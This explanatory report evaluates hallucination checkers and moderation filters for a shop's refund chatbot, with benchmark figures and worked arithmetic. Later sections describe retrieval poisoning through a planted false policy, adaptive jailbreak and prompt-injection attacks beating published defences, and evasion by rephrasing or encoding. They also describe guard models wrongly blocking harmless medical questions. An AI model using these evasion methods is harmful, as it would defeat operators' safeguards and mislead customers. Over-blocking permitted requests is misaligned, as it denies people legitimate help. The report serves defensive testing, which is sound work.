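Researchers test grounding checks on claims that people have labelled by hand. RAGTruth, a widely used collection, contains responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2 models that were asked to answer questions, summarize articles and turn structured data into prose. According to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a software vendor's paper, the annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The models in RAGTruth are now several generations old, so a check that scores well on it may not do as well on the errors that current models make.

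*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small checkers and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines RAGTruth with other labelled datasets. GPT-4 generated realistic factual errors for the checkers' training data. The best of the original checkers, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, later took first place on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard.

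Vectara, a company that sells document search and chatbots, publishes HHEM, whose open version has 110 million parameters. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes two larger alternatives, Lynx and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Lynx is an open model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Granite Guardian 3.3 has 8 billion parameters and answers yes or no, with its reasoning if the developer wants it.

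*FaithBench* (2024) reported the most discouraging early result. Detectors were right only about half the time on summaries by ten models current at the time. The benchmark uses articles on which existing detectors often disagreed, so this score is for hard cases and does not estimate how often a checker fails in ordinary use.

### Results from 2025

Most of these tests report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that passes everything gets 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

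*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on summaries from four datasets. On the RAGTruth summaries, HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 64%, Bespoke-MiniCheck 79%, and GPT-4o 85% with the best prompt tried. On FaithBench, the same three scored 53%, 56% and 63%. The FaithBench articles were selected partly using HHEM and GPT-4o, which probably lowered their scores there. Several of the researchers worked for Vectara, which makes HHEM, so HHEM's poor result is more believable than a good one would have been.

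Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on the errors in each, and had it judge a tenth. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%. It missed 19% of the summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones. A shop can't use this method on most live replies, because nobody has annotated nine earlier answers to the same question. Annotating answers might be worth the work for the few questions customers ask every day.

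A checker's rank also depends on the text being checked. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Lynx did better than MiniCheck and HHEM on average across all the test sets, but Bespoke-MiniCheck beat Lynx on SummEval, a collection of summaries.

Two checkers with similar scores can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared Bespoke-MiniCheck, which averaged 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, with GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. Godbole and Jia therefore advise that before relying on a checker, developers compare its verdicts with human judgements on their own kind of text.

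### What replaced them in 2026

Decision models have replaced the 2025 leaders on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. These models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability without writing any text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, five companies' decision models held the top five places in November 2026. The best had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%, only about two points above Bespoke-MiniCheck.

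Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, a system that asks up to three models about each part of a claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. Its average was also 79.5%, with a margin of error of about one point either way, so nobody can tell from this test whether it is better than the best single model. The test was careful for a vendor's. Hobbs and Hinson fixed the system in advance, ran it once on all 29,320 test claims, and published its verdicts so that others can check the score.

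Balanced accuracy can hide the errors that matter most to a shop. Two employees of the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, do Rosario and Atef, compared a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The balanced accuracies were 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, too close to show which was better. But Jev passed 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra passed 28. The table gives the miss rates and false positive rates from both studies. The false positive rates for Jev and Astra were calculated from the published results.

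| Checker | Claims tested | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 495 | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 495 | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Commercial decision model A | 29,320 | 33.4% | 10.9% |
| Commercial decision model B | 29,320 | 33.7% | 11.6% |
| GauntletScore | 29,320 | 22.8% | 18.1% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. Do Rosario and Atef pooled all their claims for these rates, while Hobbs and Hinson averaged over 11 datasets and weighted each equally. In both studies, though, the checkers that caught more invented claims also rejected more good ones.

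Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents. Do Rosario and Atef also tried combining them, using Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and Astra's otherwise. This cut the cost to $2.92 but missed 19.2% of the unsupported claims. For a refund chatbot with modest traffic, Astra alone seems the better choice despite its extra false alarms, because it would prevent some false promises for less than a cent per claim. The shop would need a good way to handle those false alarms, such as passing the customer to an employee.

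Jev was much more reliable when its confidence was high. Among the 35% of claims with the highest confidence, it missed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones. A shop could display those replies at once, but it would need another method for the other 65% of claims.

The number of errors that reach customers also depends on how many the chatbot makes. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard for October 2026, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI invented something in 6.5% to 19.2% of their summaries. Vectara counts these errors with HHEM, so the rates are rough. If 10% of a chatbot's replies contained an invented claim and the check missed a fifth of them, 2% of all replies would still mislead a customer. The share of flagged replies that are wrong also depends on how common errors are, as it does for moderation filters.

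Microsoft and Amazon offer grounding checks through their cloud services, Azure and Bedrock. The three comparisons by Tamber and colleagues, Do Rosario and Atef, and Hobbs and Hinson include neither service, so they provide little evidence of how well those checks work.

### Wrong and poisoned documents

A grounding check cannot detect an error in its own sources. Keeping the highest score for each claim makes this worse, because one wrong passage is enough for a false claim to pass. Suppose the shop's files contain both the current refund policy and an old one that allowed refunds for 60 days. A reply that tells a customer they have 60 days might score 0.08 against the current policy and 0.98 against the old one. The check keeps the 0.98 and passes the reply.

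An attacker can exploit the same rule. An outsider who can plant an instruction in a product review can also plant a false refund policy there, and a filter for prompt injection may miss it because it contains no instruction. If the model repeats the false policy, the reply counts as grounded. The shop can reduce the risk by checking claims about refunds only against its official policy and by deleting old versions of that policy. It could also make the check look for passages that contradict a claim as well as passages that support it.

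### Small errors in familiar wording

The score of 0.08 for the 60-day claim makes the checker look better than it should. The claim differs from the policy by a single number, and seven of its nine pairs of neighbouring words also appear in the policy. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by this kind of overlap. Among summaries and long answers with the most overlap, the checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims. The checkers also rejected many supported claims that were worded differently from the source. Both results suggest that the checkers relied partly on matching words.

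Hobbs and Hinson found the same weakness in newer models. In one set of news summaries, their decision model A judged each summary as a whole and caught only 21 of the 57 that contained an unsupported statement. GauntletScore, which examined the parts separately, caught 33. Many of the errors that only GauntletScore caught were single incorrect details, such as a time or quantity, according to an analysis by AI agents that nobody checked.

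Splitting a summary into claims does not always help. When Tamber and colleagues did this, HHEM's average balanced accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1%, but Bespoke-MiniCheck's fell from 73.5% to 71.2%. A claim can lose part of its meaning when a model extracts it from a paragraph, and the checker then evaluates a statement that differs slightly from what the chatbot wrote.

GauntletScore has a rule that compares numbers directly, which could catch the 60-day error. In the test, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. A reply can express the same quantity differently, as when it turns "12 months" into "a year". A rule written for one shop's policy, with its short list of permitted periods, should do better than a general one.

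### Several passages, sums and negation

Some correct claims are supported only by combining passages. Suppose an order record gives a delivery date of June 1, the policy allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, and the chatbot tells the customer that her refund period ended on July 1. Neither document alone supports the July date, so a checker that scores one passage at a time will probably flag a correct reply.

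Godbole and Jia measured this effect by making Bespoke-MiniCheck read long documents in pieces of about 500 tokens. They looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any one piece. On 8 of 11 datasets, the checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of these claims. The opposite change always affected fewer than 5%. Giving the checker both documents together avoids the problem if they fit within its input limit.

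The July 1 claim also requires a calculation. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested arithmetic on 2,634 claims made from school maths problems, half with the right answer and half with a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Bespoke-MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.3%, and the paper's own 1-billion-parameter model, which writes out its reasoning first, scored 52.2%. Further training on scientific and arithmetic examples raised that model's score to 61.0%. A frontier model would very likely do better, but the paper did not test one on these claims. For a refund deadline, ordinary code can add 30 days to the delivery date and give the chatbot the result, so no model has to do the sum.

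Negation causes errors because "the shop refunds opened goods" and "the shop does not refund opened goods" share nearly all their words. On a set of scientific claims, 33% of the errors by Rao and colleagues' model were mistakes about negation or time, and another 41% were rejections of claims that the source supported. These are shares of the model's errors, so they don't measure how often it misread a "not".

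### Long documents

A checker can more easily miss the relevant sentence in a longer source. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, decision model A had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% with source documents under 200 words and 74.7% with documents of 800 words or more. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The longer documents come from a different mix of datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop.

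Long replies have a similar effect, because the check's errors on single claims add up. Godbole and Jia used GPT-4 Turbo to estimate how often other models invented claims when summarizing interviews. In the worst case, its estimate was 13 percentage points too low for single claims and 30 points too low for whole summaries. A shop that uses its grounding check to monitor the chatbot's overall error rate could therefore get a badly misleading figure.

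### When people disagree about the right answer

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct, but people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. FaithBench has two labels for uncertain cases. "Benign" covers statements missing from the source but supported by general knowledge, such as the remark about worn seals. "Questionable" covers cases the annotators could not classify clearly. Agreement between annotators was low for both labels.

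A checker's score depends on how the evaluation treats benign and questionable statements. The original FaithBench evaluation counted benign statements as acceptable and questionable ones as errors, while Tamber and colleagues left both out. LLM-AggreFact would count a benign statement as unsupported. FaithJudge was inconsistent on benign summaries, flagging 34 of the 84.

Some benchmark labels may be wrong. Tamber and colleagues noticed mistakes in FaithBench. When Rao and colleagues prepared their training data, GPT-4o-mini's answers differed from about 21% of the LLM-AggreFact labels they gave it. They discarded those examples without checking whether the model or the label was wrong. On ExpertQA, one of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, every leading system scores close to 60%. Its claims may be unusually hard to check, or its labels may be too inconsistent for any system to match. If many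 labels are unreliable, the small gain at the top of the leaderboard since 2025 may understate how much the checkers have improved.

A shop that labels its own test replies can avoid some of this by first writing down what counts as an error. It might count any unsupported statement about refunds, prices or delivery as an error, but accept general advice about kettles that an employee judges correct.

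## How accurate are moderation filters?

A grounding check can compare a reply with the shop's own documents. A moderation filter has only a policy and its training to go on, so researchers test it on messages that people have already labelled harmful or acceptable. Besides the miss rate (harmful messages passed) and the false positive rate (acceptable messages flagged), such tests can give a filter's precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful:

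precision = harmful messages flagged / all messages flagged

A filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, depends partly on how common harmful messages are. If they are rare, even a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. A filter that catches 98% of the harmful messages flags 980 of them. If its false positive rate is 6.4%, it also flags 6,336 of the 99,000 acceptable messages. Only 980 of its 7,316 flags are correct, a precision of 13%. A false positive rate of 1.3% would cut the wrong flags to 1,287 and raise the precision to 43%, but most flags would still be wrong.

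If 10% of the messages were harmful, the first filter, unchanged, would have a precision of 63%. Harmful messages often make up half or more of a test set, so a filter's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in a shop.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical queries and 1,000 harmless questions from medical exams. The paper's appendix lists false positive rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard 3 1B (the version with 1 billion parameters) and 1.3% for ShieldGemma 2B, but its main table lists 7.4% and 5.3%. The main table also lists ShieldGemma as catching 98.5% of the dangerous queries, although the table's own count, 1,044 of 1,100, is 94.9%. OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 46% according to both parts of the paper. This report's table applies each set of figures to the shop's 100,000 messages.

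| Filter and source of the figures | Harmful messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B, appendix | 980 | 6,336 | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, main table | 986 | 7,326 | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, appendix | 980 | 1,287 | 43% |
| ShieldGemma 2B, main table | 949 | 5,247 | 15% |
| OpenAI's endpoint, main table | 460 | 198 | 70% |

The result for Llama Guard hardly changes, but ShieldGemma's apparent advantage depends on which part of the paper is right. OpenAI's endpoint has the best precision because it flags so few messages, and it would miss 540 of the 1,000 harmful ones. These figures don't transfer directly to a shop, because its customers write differently from medical examiners.

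### What a block costs

If a shop used the first filter in the table and refused every flagged message, it would turn away 6,336 customers who had done nothing wrong. If employees reviewed the flagged messages instead, they would have to read about seven to find a harmful one. The harmless medical questions that Llama Guard blocked included one about easing breathing distress in dying patients.

Blocking can also do harm when the filter correctly flags a dangerous query. Li and colleagues put filters in front of several chatbots and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini grade the outcome for each dangerous query. Without a filter, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe reply to 1.6% of the queries. It scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness because it usually declined the dangerous part and offered safe advice. With Llama Guard in front, unsafe replies fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3 because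 most replies were now bare refusals. Someone who asks about a lethal dose may need to hear where to get help, and the filter stopped the model from telling them. A developer can recover some of the lost helpfulness by writing a better refusal message for each category.

Llama Guard helped a weaker model much more. Mistral 7B gave unsafe replies to 38.9% of the queries without a filter and 0.1% with Llama Guard. OpenAI's endpoint lowered Mistral's rate only to 22.9%. It left Llama's at 1.6% despite blocking nearly half of the queries, evidently because Llama would have handled those queries safely anyway. A filter's miss rate therefore doesn't show how much safer it makes a chatbot, so developers should also test the filter and the main model together.

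### Ten guard models on familiar and new prompts

Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, compared ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025). He took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations, and the other 145 were new. He ran each model once on every prompt.

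Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy, labelling 85.3% of all prompts correctly (95% confidence interval: 83.4% to 87.1%). WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, scored 82.8%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored 81.0%. A community version of Llama Guard had the lowest score, 38.0%.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here because 65% of the prompts were harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have scored 65% and beaten seven of the ten models. Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 48.4% because it missed 78% of the harmful prompts, but it passed 97.3% of the acceptable ones, against 91.2% for Qwen3Guard. If only 1% of the prompts had been harmful, the same error rates would have given Llama Guard an accuracy of 97% and Qwen3Guard 91%.

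Many of the new prompts present a questionable request as research or company business, or put emotional pressure on the chatbot. Young reports that nine of the models were less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Some of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A filter that passes nearly everything scores higher on the public set because a larger share of those prompts are acceptable. The table removes this effect by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each model caught. These estimates, calculated from the published results, are ranges because the paper doesn't report results separately for the ten acceptable prompts in the new set.

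| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

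Llama Guard's accuracy was 26 points lower on the new prompts, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three best models caught far fewer of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the earlier one.

Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B as a possible choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell least on new prompts. This seems poor advice, because the model labelled only half of the harmful prompts correctly and got a third of the acceptable ones wrong. Even a filter that labelled prompts by tossing a coin would be equally accurate on old and new prompts.

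Two models answered some prompts instead of labelling them: Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (11.1% of its replies) and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model (13.6%). When a prompt asked for a role-play in which a customer could return goods without limit, the Nemotron model played the shop assistant and asked for an order number. Some of the other answers contained harmful material, including a complete disinformation article. Young warns that this turns the filter into a source of harmful content. In a normal chatbot the user never sees a guard model's output, so the more common danger is that the parser finds no label in it.

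A filter's score depends on how the parser treats replies without a readable label. Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B allowed 12.5% of the harmful prompts and labelled only 49.9% correctly. The rest probably produced unreadable replies, which Young counted as errors. An application that fails closed, blocking any prompt that doesn't get a readable label, would have kept most of the harmful prompts from reaching the main model.

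### Had the models seen the test prompts before?

Young suggests contamination as one explanation for the drop. A guard model trained on the public test prompts could recognize them without being able to judge unfamiliar ones.

This is plausible, because makers of guard models train on public collections. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained their guard model, ExpGuard, partly on jailbreaks from the research collection that supplied 500 of Young's prompts. ExpGuard was not among the ten models Young tested, and outsiders can't check the training data of most of those ten. Wu and colleagues list unpublished in-house training data for every version of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma that they examined.

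Chance is very unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's drop of 57 percentage points, since the margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points.

Difficulty is a stronger alternative explanation. Young wrote the new prompts to probe weaknesses he expected to find, and many of them contain no obviously dangerous words, while the public sets consist largely of blatant requests and well-known jailbreaks. A model that had never seen any of the prompts could still find the new ones harder. To separate contamination from difficulty, Young would have needed new prompts of the same kind as the public ones. A model that had memorized the public prompts should do worse on close imitations of them, while a model that had learned to recognize that kind of prompt should do about equally well on both.

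A guard model may also have learned the style of public jailbreaks without having seen the exact prompts. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in guard models that judge images, sound and video as well as text. The models wrongly flagged many combinations of typical jailbreak wording with harmless pictures and recordings. They also flagged some inputs in which a blank image or silence had replaced the original content.

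Some of Young's labels are also debatable. He expected a filter to flag a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, though it asks for ordinary safety advice. In another prompt, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the 30-day return period. A shop would want its chatbot to explain the policy kindly, so blocking the message would be a mistake. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, which shows only that they interpreted the labels in the same way.

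Wrong labels can't account for the whole drop, though. For Qwen3Guard to have caught 90% of the truly harmful new prompts, at least 80 of the 135 harmful labels would have to be wrong. Harder prompts and a different style probably explain much of the rest. Contamination may have contributed, but Young acknowledges that he cannot prove it, and its effect cannot be measured from his study.

### Why Llama Guard looks strong in one study and weak in another

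Llama Guard 3 1B caught 98.6% of the dangerous queries in the medical study but only 57.6% of Young's harmful prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 8B caught just 21.8% of Young's prompts. But when Choi and colleagues tested the 8B version on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, it must have caught at least 97.8% of them to get the score they report.

The results probably differ mainly because the tests contain different kinds of prompts. Meta trained Llama Guard to sort content into fourteen risk categories. The medical queries mention poisons, overdoses and other dangers that fit those categories, even when the writer claims to be a doctor. About 700 of Young's 935 harmful prompts are jailbreaks from public collections, and many of these tell a chatbot to adopt a character that has no rules. Such a prompt may contain nothing that fits a risk category. Across all ten models, the average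 error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's plainly harmful requests, but about 55% on the two jailbreak collections. A filter for harmful content therefore won't necessarily block jailbreaks.

This doesn't explain every difference. Llama Guard 3 1B wrongly flagged 36% of the acceptable prompts in Young's test, which were mostly ordinary conversations, but only 6% or 7% of the medical exam questions. The 8B version flagged under 3% of the same conversations. A guard model's instruction template can affect its accuracy, and ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across the seven templates Young tried. But the 1B Llama Guard's accuracy moved by only about 3 points, so its template was not the problem. The cause may be how each study ran the model or read its answers.

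Other comparisons also combine different tasks. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guard models on 13 public datasets. The average miss rates were 46% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 49% for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 59% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, with false positive rates of 7%, 6% and 10% respectively. Several of the datasets test prompt injection hidden in documents or tool results, where the text may look like a routine instruction. The averages are useful to a developer who wants one guard model to cover all these threats, but they don't separately measure how well the models detect abuse or dangerous advice.

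### Specialist subjects and other languages

Harm can be hard to recognize without specialist knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a precautionary reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may want help with fraud, but a filter that doesn't recognize the term could classify the request as harmless.

To test this, Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and acceptable prompts about them. They report F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught:

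F1 = 2 × precision × share caught / (precision + share caught)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter with perfect precision that catches only 10% of the harmful prompts has an F1 of 18%. The table shows F1 scores for prompts.

| Filter | Public tests, average | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.8% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
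| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 48.1% | 6.0% | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 36.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The hosted services caught almost nothing in the specialist fields. Their fixed categories do not obviously cover, for example, a request to disguise an asset's value. A bank using one of these services would need another check for financial misconduct.

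The same process produced both ExpGuard's training data and the test, so its lead is less impressive than it looks. When Choi and colleagues retrained it without the specialist examples, its overall F1 on the specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's 84.4%. Three language models supplied the labels, and people with banking experience checked only the financial ones. Some of the labels are questionable. One legal prompt is labelled harmful because it asks how to select a jury that excludes people with varied views, which lawyers might regard as improper, tactical or both.

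Guard models also missed many of the unsafe instructions in *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents doing professional work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B recognized 50.5% of the instructions as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard 8B recognized 10.9%. General-purpose models did much better when asked to judge safety. Developers of chatbots that give professional advice or carry out tasks should therefore also test a general-purpose model as the filter, although it will usually be slower and cost more.

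There is less evidence on how accurate filters are in languages other than English. Young cites two earlier studies that found guard models consistently less accurate outside English, but he used only English prompts, as did Choi and colleagues for ExpGuard. A shop with customers in several countries can't assume that a filter's English error rates apply to other languages. It needs to test the filter on labelled messages in each language, written by people who speak it, because translations may lose the slang and insults that customers use.

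### Identity terms and wrong flags

A filter can have a low average false positive rate and still flag text about some groups far more often than text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on English sentences from the web that mention people's gender or region of origin. The table shows the share of sentences each model flagged.

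| Guard model | Mentions men | Mentions women | Mentions cisgender people | Mentions transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one word list or older classifier had already flagged. An ordinary message that mentions a woman doesn't have a 30% chance of being blocked.

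The comparison also doesn't prove that the identity terms caused the extra flags, because the sentences about different groups may differ in subject. For example, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from pornographic pages or advertisements. A better test would use pairs of sentences identical except for the identity term. A shop could easily do this by taking a hundred ordinary complaints, changing how the customer describes herself, and checking whether the filter's verdict changes.

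Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. This is evidence of over-blocking, but the share of wrong flags in a live chatbot could be different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also asked to weigh the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of keeping it, so they could find a sentence offensive and still want to keep it. The two students often disagreed with each other about which sentences to remove.

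### When guard models disagree

Two filters can agree on most messages and still flag largely different ones. Suppose each of two filters flags 100 of the shop's 1,000 messages, and 40 of the flagged messages are the same. Both filters pass 840 messages, so they agree on 880, or 88%. But because both pass nearly everything, they would agree on 82% even if each chose its 100 messages at random. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

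kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

In the study by Stranisci and colleagues, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60. Llama Guard's kappa was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard, about the same as in the example. Differences between the models' policies explain at least part of this disagreement. Among sentences that the word lists and older classifiers had passed, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's were for toxic language or unfair portrayals of groups. Qwen3Guard's most common reasons were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. A shop that switched models would therefore change its rules as well as its error rates.

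Combining filters doesn't remove the problem. If the shop in the example blocked any message that either filter flagged, it would block 160 messages instead of 100. If it blocked only those that both flagged, it would block 40. The first choice lowers the miss rate and raises the false positive rate, and the second does the opposite.

Benchmarks disagree in the same way. Wang and colleagues found conflicting labels when they combined 37 datasets, because each dataset defined risk differently. They relabelled many of the samples under one policy, using several language models and human corrections. A high score on the combined benchmark means that a filter's labels match that policy, which may differ from the shop's.

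### Testing a filter before relying on it

As with a grounding check, a shop should first define what counts as an error by writing down what the filter must block and what it must pass. The policy might block threats against staff but pass swearing about a broken kettle. Two employees can then separately label the same few hundred messages. If they often disagree, the policy is too vague for any filter to follow reliably.

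The acceptable messages should be a random sample of the shop's own traffic, with personal data removed. Exam questions and public conversations contain few angry refund requests, so they can't show how often a filter would block these requests.

The test prompts must also be new to the filter. Researchers try to ensure this by removing near-duplicates. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), a study of a filter that compares messages with stored examples, excluded any test prompt that matched a stored one exactly or shared its first 200 characters. Choi and colleagues removed prompts that were too similar in meaning. A shop that has downloaded a guard model can more simply test it on messages that customers wrote after the model's release.

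A random sample of traffic will contain too few harmful messages to measure a filter's miss rate accurately. If 1% of messages are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, and a filter that catches nine of them could have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%. Checking only the flagged messages measures the filter's precision but finds none of its misses. The operator has to collect harmful messages separately, from past incidents and from employees who write realistic examples. The measured catch rate will still overstate how well the filter stops determined attackers, who can rewrite a message until it passes.

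Both error rates need a confidence interval. A common approximation for a measured rate *p* on *n* messages is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the false positive rate of 1.3% on 1,000 exam questions, the formula gives a range of 0.6% to 2.0%. In the example with 100,000 messages, the filter's precision could be anywhere from 33% to 62%. The formula fails when a filter makes no errors. The upper limit is then roughly 3 / *n*, so a filter that wrongly flags none of 300 messages could still have a false positive rate as high as 1%.

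Some companies can't let employees read customers' messages, so they can't label those messages to test a guard model. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried using a second model to predict whether a guard model's verdicts were correct, without any labels for the data being checked. With GPT-5.4 as the second model, predictions about Granite Guardian's verdicts were right as much as 84% of the time on average, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict, which is Granite Guardian's own accuracy. For Qwen3Guard, the gain was smaller, and GPT-5.4 did better than trusting every verdict on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on its instructions. This method could help a company find likely errors, but it is not reliable enough to replace a labelled test.

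The results apply only to the configuration the shop tested, so the shop should record the exact model version, instructions, threshold and parser, and run the test again if any of these change. It should choose the threshold using different messages from those in the final test. The provider of a hosted service may change the model, so the shop should ask for a fixed version. If the provider doesn't offer one, the shop can send the same test messages every week and compare the scores.

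## Why do filters fail against people who try to get past them?

A test set holds the same messages every time, but an attacker can change a blocked message and send it again. Suppose each attempt against the shop's filter has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A program can send 300 messages in a few minutes, so the filter may only briefly delay someone who keeps trying.

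### Why retries are not independent

Real attempts affect one another, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Many filters always give the same verdict on the same text, so sending one message 100 times works no better than sending it once. Some requests are also much harder to get past a filter than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests get through on 10% of attempts, and the rest never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request has only a 10% chance of success.

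In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, paid people to attack one of its filters. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and their success varied widely by question. They succeeded on the hardest question in only four of their reports, but on the easiest in more than 30.

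Attackers learn from each block. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or revises the attack to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks, using automated searches and human effort. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used a range of techniques, so the result is not only about filters.

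*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that the defences that did best on 420 fixed cases let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive test used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so 50% probably overstates the general rate.

Some narrow checks do much better. Looking for a known secret in a reply, for example, is far easier than judging whether the reply is harmful. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model tried to make chatbots reveal secrets, using their replies to improve its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the chatbot's model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's own code, which examined each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

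### How people evade filters

Rewording a harmful request can get it past a filter because a classifier learns from examples and can depend too much on how they are phrased. In Anthropic's test, one of the two most common strategies in the best reports was rephrasing a harmful question to sound innocent.

Encoding disguises the text itself, and it can work either because the filter cannot read the disguised text or because the filter reads it and still labels it safe. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these failures apart in Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize harmful content from a guard model's internal calculations on ordinary text. They then tested the probe on the guard model's calculations for disguised versions of other prompts.

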